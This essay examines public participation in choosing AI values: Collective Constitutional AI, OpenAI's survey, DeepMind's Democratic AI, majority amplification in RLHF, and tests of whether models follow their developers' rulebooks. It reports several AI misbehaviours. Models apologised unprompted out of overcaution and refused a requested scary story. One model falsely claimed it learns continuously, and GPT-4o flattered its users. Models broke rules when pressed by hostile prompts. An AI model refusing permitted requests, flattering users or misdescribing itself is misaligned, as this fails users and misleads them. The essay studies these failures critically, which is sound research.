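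The cut-off gave each group nearly a veto. Even if one group was unanimous, a statement failed unless at least 72.3% of the other group agreed. If the smaller group had 386 members and all of them voted, 107 of them, about 10% of all participants, could block a statement that everyone else supported.

A minority spread through both groups has no such protection. If a religious minority makes up 5% of each group, and all its members reject a statement everyone else accepts, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement passes easily. Even a minority of 14% would lose, since 0.86 × 0.86 is about 0.74. People who care intensely about one issue but otherwise vote like their neighbours do not form a group of their own, so the score does not protect them from being outvoted.

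The result also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement that 90% of people in every group support scores 0.81 and passes with two groups, but would score 0.59 and fail with five.

The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, which is 92 more than the 1,002 participants. The extra 92 are probably invalid participants whom the researchers later removed, since Anthropic says in its blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* that its figure of the two groups shows the raw data from before that removal. Whichever group the 92 came from, removing them would leave the 76% in the example between about 74% and 79%. The reported average of 34 votes per person is also slightly low, because 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each.

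### The decisions the researchers kept

The participants supplied most of the ideas, but Anthropic and CIP made the decisions that turned them into a trained model.

| Decision | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|
| Who counted as the public | US adults who already read and talked about AI |
| Seed statements | 21 examples to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution |
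| Moderation | CIP alone applied criteria that it and Anthropic had set |
| Rewording | The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions |
| Threshold | They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution |
| Training method | Anthropic's own, with its existing prompts |

Huang and colleagues doubt that the seed statements affected the outcome much, because only the first few voters were likely to see them. Still, at least nine of the 21 are recognisable in the final constitution, including those on human rights and torture, which appear almost word for word. Participants might well have proposed these themselves.

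Moderation could matter more. CIP removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no means of doing so. That was reasonable in 2023, but if an AI governed people, whether it should report them to the police would be one of the most important questions to put to a vote.

The threshold had no independent justification. The researchers set it so that the public constitution would match the number of ideas in Anthropic's, because they feared that training might fail on a very different text. This was sensible engineering, but it made the level of agreement a public principle needed depend on the length of a company document. If Anthropic had written a longer constitution, the threshold would have been lower and more divisive statements would have passed.

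The researchers removed duplicates from the public constitution so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic is unsure whether removing the duplicates was right, since keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better.

Some training choices probably mattered more than any single principle. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful answers. Anthropic corrected this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. How much usefulness a model should give up for caution is a question about values, but participants did not vote on it. They also had no influence on the training for helpfulness, which used the same human ratings for both models.

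Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models. It later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of the prompts. A principle about disabled people, for example, has little effect if the grader rarely has a reason to apply it.

### How far Anthropic's control was reduced

The researchers found that only about half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore did not choose this model's values alone. The participants had more influence than the Swiss residents who rated the Apertus Charter, because they could propose their own principles.

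Anthropic and CIP still controlled the procedure, and a participant whose statement CIP removed had nowhere to appeal. Their control alone is a weak objection, since someone has to design every procedure. But election officials, who also decide how to word a ballot, answer to courts and parliaments.

The researchers published their data and code, which makes their choices much easier to challenge. A critic can recalculate the constitution with a lower threshold or restore the duplicates, but cannot make Anthropic train a model on the new version.

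Anthropic also decided how to use the result. In the instructions, it told participants that it would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", but it trained a small research model on them. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes the Claude model then in public use as trained on the company's own constitution. Anthropic has since changed that constitution, and Vice's *Claude’s Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the main author of the version released in January 2026.

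Anthropic therefore had final control throughout. The experiment weakened the objection to developer control for one research model, but not for the Claude that people were using at the time. Going further would have required Anthropic to commit in advance to using the public's constitution, or an outside body to have the power to make it do so.

### What the constitution leaves out

Two of the seed statements were about whether the AI should favor the common good or individual liberty. One put the collective interest above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both statements, so neither was included in the constitution, which therefore does not address a conflict that shapes much of tax and health policy.

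A filter that selects for consensus will tend to remove such questions. This does little harm to a chatbot, which can describe both positions and leave the choice to the user. But an AI ruler has to set the tax rate, and if its constitution doesn't settle what the rate should be, the decision will depend on something else, such as its pretraining or the grader model's preferences.

Huang and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that public participation might "transcend partisan divides". They measured how divided people were on each statement as 1 minus the difference between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median score was low, at 0.25. But many of the statements are about traits such as honesty and good manners, so this agreement has the same weakness as the Swiss respondents' agreement with the Apertus Charter.

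The adopted principles can also conflict. One favours the most creative answer, while another favours the one that keeps closest to the facts. The researchers acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts without guidance, although they think people will need much more say in how this is done. Participants never ranked the principles, so the constitution doesn't record which ones they cared about most.

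The constitution opposes AI rule fairly clearly, since Principle 7 favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." The researchers assembled this principle from three statements participants had submitted, and none of the seed statements had suggested it. A government that put this model in power would go against the text that was supposed to give the model its democratic credentials, just as it would by putting Apertus in power without changing Article 10 of its Charter. However, no principle in the final constitution mentions democracy, although one seed statement proposed that the AI should support it.

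### How the resulting model behaved

The public's principles did not make the model less capable. It scored 72.3% on the general knowledge test MMLU and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test that leaves out the information needed to answer a question and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For instance, it might describe an old man and a young man and ask which struggled with a phone. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. The improvement was especially large for disability, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be due to the public's principle on accessibility.

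Human raters also compared the models in conversation and found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' safety scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer one model about 53 times in 100. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the results table, so it is unclear which model did better, but the difference was small either way.

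On contentious topics, the public model was more likely to take a position where there was evidence. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the standard model gave no view. It also said that dogfights should be banned, while the standard model declined to advise. But it refused more often to answer survey questions about political opinions, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for impartiality.

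The principles also had some effects that participants probably did not intend. One principle was to prefer answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously, while the standard model correctly answered that it does not change with new experiences. The public model gave the more flattering answer even though participants had also voted for several principles about honesty. Another popular principle, against scary responses, seems to have made the public model refuse to tell a frightening story to a user who had asked for one.

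Two of the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples do not show how often such differences occur. Huang and colleagues also admit that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. Its behaviour changed in ways that fit the new text, which is encouraging but does not show that it had learned the principles.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

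OpenAI ran its own exercise two years later. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, much as Anthropic's constitution does. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge between 5 and 20 prompts each, ranking four possible answers to every prompt and giving their reasons. OpenAI chose prompts where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.

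This avoids one weakness of the earlier experiment, because someone who has to rank four answers about abortion reveals what they think fairness requires. But nobody sees the whole set of rules or considers how they fit together.

OpenAI then used a model to rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. As with Apertus, the comparison depended on how an AI system interpreted a written text, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have interpreted it differently.

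Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI chose which to adopt through an internal review. One adopted change concerned political content for a broad audience, according to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

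OpenAI had a serious reason for caution. Someone who judges one political message at a time isn't prompted to consider what would happen if a campaign sent out millions, each adapted to its reader. That is a reason for somebody to weigh the wider consequences, but not necessarily for OpenAI to do it. An elected committee or a citizens' assembly could hear the same evidence.

The survey had one advantage over the work with CIP, in that OpenAI wrote the changes it adopted into the rules for the models it sells. The public influenced a real product but could not make OpenAI adopt any change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control", but an advisory survey cannot do that.

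### Public input since then

OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, businesses that build on its models can give instructions within those limits, and users can give instructions within the limits set by both. OpenAI invited the public to comment and conceded that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. It is not clear that any public exercise changed a deployed model in 2026.

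In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hopes that communities around the world will use similar techniques to train models suited to their own cultures and needs. A community that trained and ran its own model would decide the model's values itself, and open weights make this more realistic than it was for a closed model. The community would still need expert help, since even Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained the two models without working closely with the inventors of the method. The community's model would also have no claim to govern outsiders, who had no part in choosing its principles.

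*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving citizens a decision that companies could not overrule. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months, then serve for two years and choose three model constitutions. Only AI models that followed one of the three would qualify for federal contracts. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public could submit constitutions, though members of the public would need 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would check the submissions for gaps and risks.

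Frazier's council would make the final decision on which constitutions qualify, a power that neither Anthropic's participants nor OpenAI's had. But companies would choose among the three, and could ignore all of them if they were willing to give up government business. The council would select constitutions rather than write them, and AI companies have far more time and money to draft one than citizens collecting signatures do. The government body would help compile the council's training material and vet the candidates, so it could influence the choice without making it. These are better reasons to put the training and vetting under independent supervision than to reject the council, because companies currently write these documents and the public has no binding vote on them.

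## An AI trained to win majority votes, and the people it outvotes

Collective Constitutional AI used a consensus score that gave each group of voters close to a veto, but most political votes need only a majority. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an AI to win majority votes on how to share out money. The AI was a small neural network built for a single game, and AI has advanced since, but the game is simple enough that we can see exactly who loses when an AI serves a majority.

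### The investment game

Four people played ten rounds. One of them, chosen at random to be the "head" player throughout, received 10 coins each round. The three "tail" players each received a smaller amount, such as 2 or 4, though in one version everyone received 10. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a referee divided it among the players.

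Suppose the head player contributes 5 of their 10 coins, and the three tail players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The researchers compared the AI with three familiar rules for dividing it.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
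| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins each player contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

All three rules have drawbacks. Under the strict egalitarian rule, players can contribute little and still benefit from what others put in, and contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule prevents this but preserves the head player's advantage. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the head player in the example less than they put in. When the researchers tried it with unequal players, the tail players learned to contribute more but the head players did not.

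### How the AI won, and who lost

The AI needed far more practice than human players could provide, so the researchers recorded how several thousand people played and trained neural networks to imitate them. These virtual players tended to vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they started with. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to adjust the AI's weights so that it won more virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival in simulations. New human players then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again for real money.

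The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian. It also won 62.4% against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote. Its share against the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were. In the preprint by Koster and colleagues, the AI won 64.5% when everyone received the same amount, but only 43.5% when each tail player received 2 coins. The journal article combines the two most unequal conditions, in which the AI won 47.4%, and reports no reliable difference between the two rules.

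The AI's rule paid players mostly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, which helped the tail players at the head player's expense. Anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back.

The head player could have done much worse. The researchers trained another version of the AI on simulated players who maximised their own returns, and when players were unequal, it paid mainly the three tail players. Head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and overall 57.2% of voters preferred the original. The majority therefore had a selfish reason to treat the head player tolerably, because it needed their coins. Many real minorities have no such leverage. If the fourth player had been too ill to contribute, the AI could have paid them nothing and kept the other three votes.

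Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce a "tyranny of the majority". They suggest adding minority protections, like those often found in law, to the training objective, and stress that their results do not support "AI government". In DeepMind's announcement, they say they made sure the better-off players were the minority, as in most societies. That makes the outcome easier to accept, but the same training would work just as well for a majority that wanted to take from the poor.

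The votes are also weak evidence that people would accept an AI's authority. Players did not know which referee was the AI, and a questionnaire suggested that they voted mostly, though not only, for the rule that would pay them more.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling this democratic. They describe it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and deliberation, during which people may change their minds. An algorithm that only adds up existing preferences leaves no room for that. In *Deep mechanism design*, DeepMind researchers Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) cite this criticism and accept that training on votes gives only "a limited version of democracy". They also describe a follow-up that started from a random rule and improved it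 over about seven rounds of human voting, without any rival rules chosen by researchers. This reduced the researchers' influence, but the AI still learned to please as many voters as possible.

### How ordinary preference training magnifies a majority

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. When people disagree, the trained model can favour the majority's choice by a much wider margin than the people did.

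Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. In the first step, developers train a reward model to score the answers. The standard formula links the scores to people's choices:

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For a share of 60%, the gap between the scores has to be the natural logarithm of 60/40, which is about 0.41.

In the second step, an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. The best solution to this trade-off is:

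new odds of A = starting odds × e^(gap / penalty weight)

If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, its odds were 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the new odds are e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore gives answer A about 98% of the time. Dividing by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the original odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, so even small majorities grow quickly:

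| People who prefer A | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|
| 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and reports that developers typically use penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1. Training may stop short of the best solution, so these figures show the direction it moves in, and not every model will match them. The underlying mistake is that the second step treats the gap in scores as a measure of how much better A is, when it reflects how many people prefer A.

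A penalty weight of 1 would preserve the 60/40 split only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. If it gave answer B 99% of the time, the trained model would still give B about 98.5% of the time, although most people prefer A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) finds that a lopsided starting model can wipe out a minority's opinion completely, and calls this extreme case "preference collapse".

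### Training that keeps the split or protects the worst-off

Slocum and colleagues separate the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that controls how varied its answers are. Developers can then increase variety without holding the model closer to its starting point. In theory, the right setting reproduces the split among the raters. In tests on a small open model, the method gave more varied answers than the usual approach of adding randomness word by word, with less loss of quality. But quality still fell as variety increased, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and full proportionality.

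Raters can disagree out of carelessness as well as conviction. In one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. A method that preserves the raters' disagreement also preserves these errors.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with several that together reproduce the observed split in people's preferences, and trains a separate language model on each. Developers don't have to sort people into groups beforehand. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) infers from people's choices how large each group could be, and aims to weight each group in proportion to its size. It also proposes a way to control the trade-off between proportionality and picking the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

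*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that a developer can draw on the different models at random, so that over many uses people see the full range of views. This suits a chatbot that writes stories or outlines a debate much better than it suits a ruler. If 60% of citizens want the cost of care to be tax-deductible and 40% do not, a ruler that reproduced the split would grant the deduction to six in ten households at random. Families in identical circumstances would pay different amounts of tax, with no justification for the difference.

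Proportionality makes more sense across different questions. A 40% minority might reasonably hope to get its way on some of them, as small parties do when they bargain in a coalition. If the AI sides with the same majority on every question, that minority never gets its way.

Another approach is to maximize the score of whichever group does worst. Suppose a policy scores 9 out of 10 with a group containing 60% of the people and 2 with everyone else, while a compromise scores 6 and 5. The first policy has the higher average, 6.2 against 5.6, but a method called MaxMin-RLHF chooses the compromise because its lowest score is 5 instead of 2. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that this protection weakens as the minority's share of the training data shrinks. The paper proposes learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data, which should leave less to learn from the minority's few examples.

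Protecting the worst-off group also gives power to whoever defines the groups. If people who want a racial hierarchy counted as a group, they would be unhappy with every decent policy, and the method would keep adjusting the AI to please them. Whoever defines the groups therefore has to answer Estlund's question about which points of view qualify.

None of this research has settled what an AI owes a minority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the unfairness begins when developers choose the training objective, and that auditors should examine that choice before a model goes into use. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), commercial pressure favours a single consistent set of answers unless institutions commit to preserving differences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language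 Models* (2026), a survey from October, warns that a model can match the overall split of opinion and still misrepresent particular groups. For instance, a model may give the right proportion of conservative answers but have learned a caricature of what conservatives think.

### When built-in values coerce people

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the public should choose an AI's values. They think the most promising answer is that built-in values can coerce people. If a self-driving car will not exceed a certain speed, the people who chose its values have restricted what its passenger can do, even though no one has ordered the passenger to slow down.

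Whether this counts as coercion depends on the alternatives. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its owner can use another assistant or go to a shop, and is no more coerced than a customer whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if everyone had to shop through that assistant, by law or because no practical alternative remained, its refusal would coerce anyone who wanted meat. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that keeping several differently trained AIs available could prevent this coercion, even if experts chose the values of every AI.

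That helps with chatbots but not with an AI ruler. People who dislike an open model can switch to another fork, but they would still have to pay the taxes an AI ruler set. An AI ruler also issues commands, so it needs authority as well as a justification for coercion. If nobody can prove which values are correct, a fair public choice seems the obvious way to justify imposing some of them.

Steingrüber and Baum raise two difficulties for this solution. The values that everyone accepts may be only a "lowest common normative denominator", too general to guide a system. The American participants' constitution, for example, left open how to weigh the common good against individual liberty. Somebody has to add the detail, and people who reject the addition are coerced again. Majority voting can supply any amount of detail, but only by overruling the people who disagree.

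The democratic procedure needs a justification too. Somebody has to decide who may vote, what counts as a fair discussion and how large a majority must be, and people can reasonably disagree about all of these. A vote on these rules would need rules too. DeepMind's players, for example, never voted on whether a majority should decide.

Every democracy faces this problem, so if it is a decisive objection to choosing an AI's values democratically, it is also one to electing a parliament. Existing democracies partly answer it by letting people who think the voting system is unfair campaign within it to change it, as women's suffrage movements did with the help of men who already had the vote. That answer could apply to an AI ruler only if people could still change how they choose its values after it took power.

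### What an outvoted citizen can claim

Losing a vote does not in itself give anyone a complaint. If it did, no law could bind the people who opposed it. A Jewish shopkeeper who closes on Saturdays for the Sabbath would lose a second day's trade under a Sunday closing law that 60% of voters support. But she could still argue for its repeal, seek an exemption, or join with students who want to shop on Sundays. She might also be in the majority when parliament next votes on housing.

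Suppose the same 60% vote that an AI ruler should put shared traditions before individual choice. Because of that one vote, which the shopkeeper lost, the AI decides against her repeatedly. It closes the shops on Sundays, then schedules public examinations on Saturdays, refuses planning permission for an unfamiliar place of worship, and gives school meals contracts to firms that serve traditional food.

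She has lost more than she would have in a series of separate votes. Many people who supported the principle were thinking about Sundays and might have sided with her about examinations, but nobody asked them. Under ordinary lawmaking, a majority has to form again for each new law, and often it doesn't. A vote on values lets a majority win on questions it has never considered. She also has less chance to persuade anyone, because a legislator can decide that tradition matters less than they thought, but the AI is supposed to apply the value it was given.

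The loss can also become permanent, because the AI's decisions about schools, broadcasting and public funding will affect what the next generation of voters believes, and so whether they ever reconsider the AI's values.

Her claim, then, is that one defeat should not settle all later questions, and that she should keep a real chance of changing the result. She does not claim that the AI should have adopted her values. Parliamentary democracy only partly meets this claim, because some minorities lose almost every vote for generations. Their complaint is at least as strong under an elected government, so it is not specific to AI.

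### Rights, supermajorities and regular revision

Supporters of democratically chosen values can reply that countries already vote on constitutions, whose principles govern later decisions. A constitution usually leaves most questions to later legislatures, whereas an AI would have to answer them all from its values. But the safeguards that make constitutions tolerable to minorities could also apply to an AI's values.

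Rights would stop the majority from deciding some matters. The shopkeeper could have a right to practise her religion without unnecessary penalties, and a human court could order the AI to move the examination. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, also proposes a non-negotiable floor that takes priority over preferences, and acknowledges that this rules out many preferences people have. Training the AI to respect such a floor would help, but the shopkeeper would still need the court in case the training failed. Even so, rights protect her only from the worst outcomes. Nobody has a right to a particular school meals contract, and a person can lose hundreds of small decisions without any of them violating a right.

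A supermajority rule would make it harder to impose divisive values. If a principle needed two-thirds support, the 60% could not have put tradition first. But the AI would still have to decide about the examinations, and without a principle it might rely on whatever it absorbed in pretraining. Parliament would have to decide such questions itself or give the AI a default that people had debated openly.

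Supermajority rules can also work against the people they are meant to protect. If a principle needed two-thirds of the vote to be repealed as well as adopted, just over a third of voters could keep it in force after most people had turned against it. It would be better to require a large majority to adopt a principle and only a simple majority to remove it.

Regular revision answers the complaint about permanence most directly. Each principle could expire after four years unless voters renewed it, and a body independent of the AI could run the vote. The shopkeeper could then campaign using the examinations and the contracts as evidence, and ask voters whether they had wanted these results. She would need to know which principle led to each decision, and she might not be able to find out if the model was opaque. Parliament could also overrule individual decisions between votes, so she would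 not have to wait four years to challenge the examination timetable.

With all of these safeguards, losing a vote on an AI's values would be much more like losing a vote on a law. The shopkeeper's objection therefore applies mostly to systems that fix their values once or let a bare majority choose them. She could still object that the AI would settle many questions nobody had voted on, though officials do this too. But the safeguards all work by changing the AI's principles or adding to them, so they would help her very little if the model went on deciding as before.

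## Whether models learn the principles they are given

If the shopkeeper's campaign succeeds, voters will drop the principle about shared traditions and tell the AI ruler to "be impartial" between religions. She will be better off only if the AI's developers then manage to change how it decides. The researchers who trained a model on the American public's principles in 2023 had no direct measure of whether it followed them. Other teams have since tested models against developers' published rulebooks and found that the models often break the rules.

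### From "be impartial" to a decision

Suppose the AI has to decide whether to hold public examinations on a Saturday. There are five steps between the new principle and that decision, and the principle can lose its effect at any of them.

First, someone has to interpret the wording. Impartiality could mean that everyone sits the examination on the same day, whatever their religion. It could also mean that no religion's members should bear a heavier burden than another's, in which case the examination moves to a weekday. OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, has a similar rule about taking an objective point of view. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) describe two answers from OpenAI's models to a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One stressed social equity, the other the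 market, and both broke the rule. The researchers doubt that a truly neutral answer to such a question always exists.

Second, developers choose the training prompts, which may have little to do with a given principle. Anthropic suspected this was true of some of the American public's principles, and it could also be true of "be impartial". Chance also affects how often each principle is used. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its method draws one principle from the constitution for each comparison between answers. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, each one in a list of 75 guides about one comparison in 75.

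Third, a reward model or another language model scores the answers, as Alibaba's model did for Apertus. The scores may depend on tone, so a courteous letter that acknowledges every faith but refuses to move the examination could score higher than a blunt one that moves it.

Fourth, training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. If balanced-sounding letters score well, the model learns to write them and may keep making the same decisions. Developers also combine several scores, and one can outweigh another. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more likely to flatter its users, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals, as Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues report in *SpecEval* (2025).

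Finally, what the model has learned must carry over to new situations. If the training examples covered only disputes between Christians, Jews and Muslims, the model might have learned only to treat those three groups alike. It would give the right answer throughout training but could still treat a Zoroastrian temple unfairly. More tests about the same three groups would not reveal the mistake.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives similar reasons why the company's models do not fully follow its rulebook. Training cannot cover every situation, it sometimes teaches the wrong lesson, and a model can produce the right answers for unintended reasons. OpenAI also usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. New laws often take effect after a delay too, but on a date that people know.

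### How often models follow their developers' rulebooks

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models using rulebooks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for every statement in the rulebooks, then used language models to grade whether each answer complied. Their main test is deliberately lenient, since a developer's model only has to pass when graded by a model from the same developer.

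*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, published in March 2026. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a paper from the company Confidential Core AI, tested models on rules from 11 documents, including the OpenAI and Anthropic rulebooks. It used four prompts for each rule, ranging from a plain request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. The table gives its results for firm rules, meaning those worded with "must", "shall" or "may not".

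| Test | Prompts | Grader | Result on the developer's own rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2,360 | A model from the same developer | Models complied in 82% (Anthropic), 76% (OpenAI) and 64% (Google) of cases |
| Guo and Wolfe | 596 | GPT-5 Thinking | OpenAI's models complied in 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking) of cases |
| Rhodes and Singer | Four for each of 397 rules | Claude Opus 4.5 | Models broke firm rules in 36% (GPT-4o), 3% (Claude Sonnet) and 0% (Claude Haiku) of cases |

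These percentages do not measure how often models break rules in ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues picked prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, while OpenAI used simple everyday requests and left out attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Google's result is the least informative, because the rules come from Sparrow, a chatbot described in 2022. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

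Rhodes and Singer tested GPT-4o against a version of the Model Spec written sixteen months after the model, which may help explain its poor result. They therefore compared it with GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that version, on only the plainest and the most hostile prompts. GPT-5.5 broke firm rules in 32% of cases and GPT-4o in 42%. But two Claude models, which Anthropic had trained to follow a different rulebook, broke OpenAI's firm rules in only 22% and 23% of the same cases. Across all the rules, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models did better on their own developer's rulebook after adjusting for one document being harder than the other. A company's general training methods may therefore affect compliance more than the rulebook it writes. If so, citizens who rewrite a model's principles may change its decisions less than they hope.

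Rhodes and Singer's method probably exaggerates the failures. Turning the rulebooks into short test statements removed some of the original qualifications, so a model could fail for using an exception that the rulebook allows. They also left out 88 rules that they could not test without asking for prohibited content, and models tend to follow such rules well. The results also depend on the grader. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o's rate of breaking firm rules was 35% with the Anthropic grader and 22.5% and 42.5% with graders from two other companies, but it did much worse than the Claude models under all three.

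Pressure made a large difference to some models. GPT-4o's compliance score fell by 21 points between the plain requests and the hostile ones, while the scores of the two Claude models hardly changed. An AI ruler would face constant pressure, because taxpayers and contractors would gain from finding wording that made it relax a rule. Testing it with only polite requests would reveal little about how it would respond to that pressure.

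Every later model did better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's test, but GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, slightly below the older GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader. OpenAI's staff reviewed the prompts by hand and checked the marking guidance against human labels. They also gave the grader a note for each prompt explaining what would count as compliance, because this made the grading more accurate. In principle the Model Spec should have been enough, but evidently even a strong model applies it better when someone explains what the writers meant.

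### Broken rules and faulty rules

A model can fail a test because the rule is badly written. Under one part of the Model Spec, models should try to prevent imminent harm but offer only generic advice and admit they lack expertise. In the work by Ahmed and colleagues, graders failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The models probably did what OpenAI's writers would have wanted, even though the rule's wording forbade it. If developers had used those grades as rewards, they would have trained the models to withhold CPR instructions.

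Another, much clearer rule is that refusals should normally take one sentence and never preach. In one example, all the graders agreed that GPT-4.1 had followed this rule and that models from Anthropic and Google had broken it. Neither of those companies wrote the rule, so this is no evidence that their training failed. But the graders' agreement suggests that citizens would get more reliable tests of their AI if they wrote specific rules, although people agree more readily on general ones.

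Sometimes a model's rules conflict, and no answer can satisfy them all. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to look for contradictions. For each contradiction it reported, the model had to describe a situation in which two rules of equal rank applied and no answer could satisfy both. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five. In one of them, a user supplies code containing an error, asks the model to add comments, and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user did not request, while another requires code that runs. OpenAI's staff welcomed the findings and began discussing them.

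Five contradictions among 405 rules is not many, though the search may have missed others. Vague rules seem to be a more common problem. Zhang and colleagues looked for them by generating over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. They gave 12 models the requests and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

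The researchers then gave three language models the whole Model Spec and asked them to grade answers from five OpenAI models. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the graders found fault with all five answers for only 1.1% of requests. This rose to 5.1% for requests on which the OpenAI models had disagreed strongly. Some of these cases involved conflicting principles. For instance, a model that answered a risky research question might break a safety rule, while one that refused might break the rule to assume good intentions. But Xie and colleagues point out that disagreement is an imperfect sign of a faulty rulebook, because models also differ in training and ability. A contradiction can also go undetected if all the models handle it in the same way.

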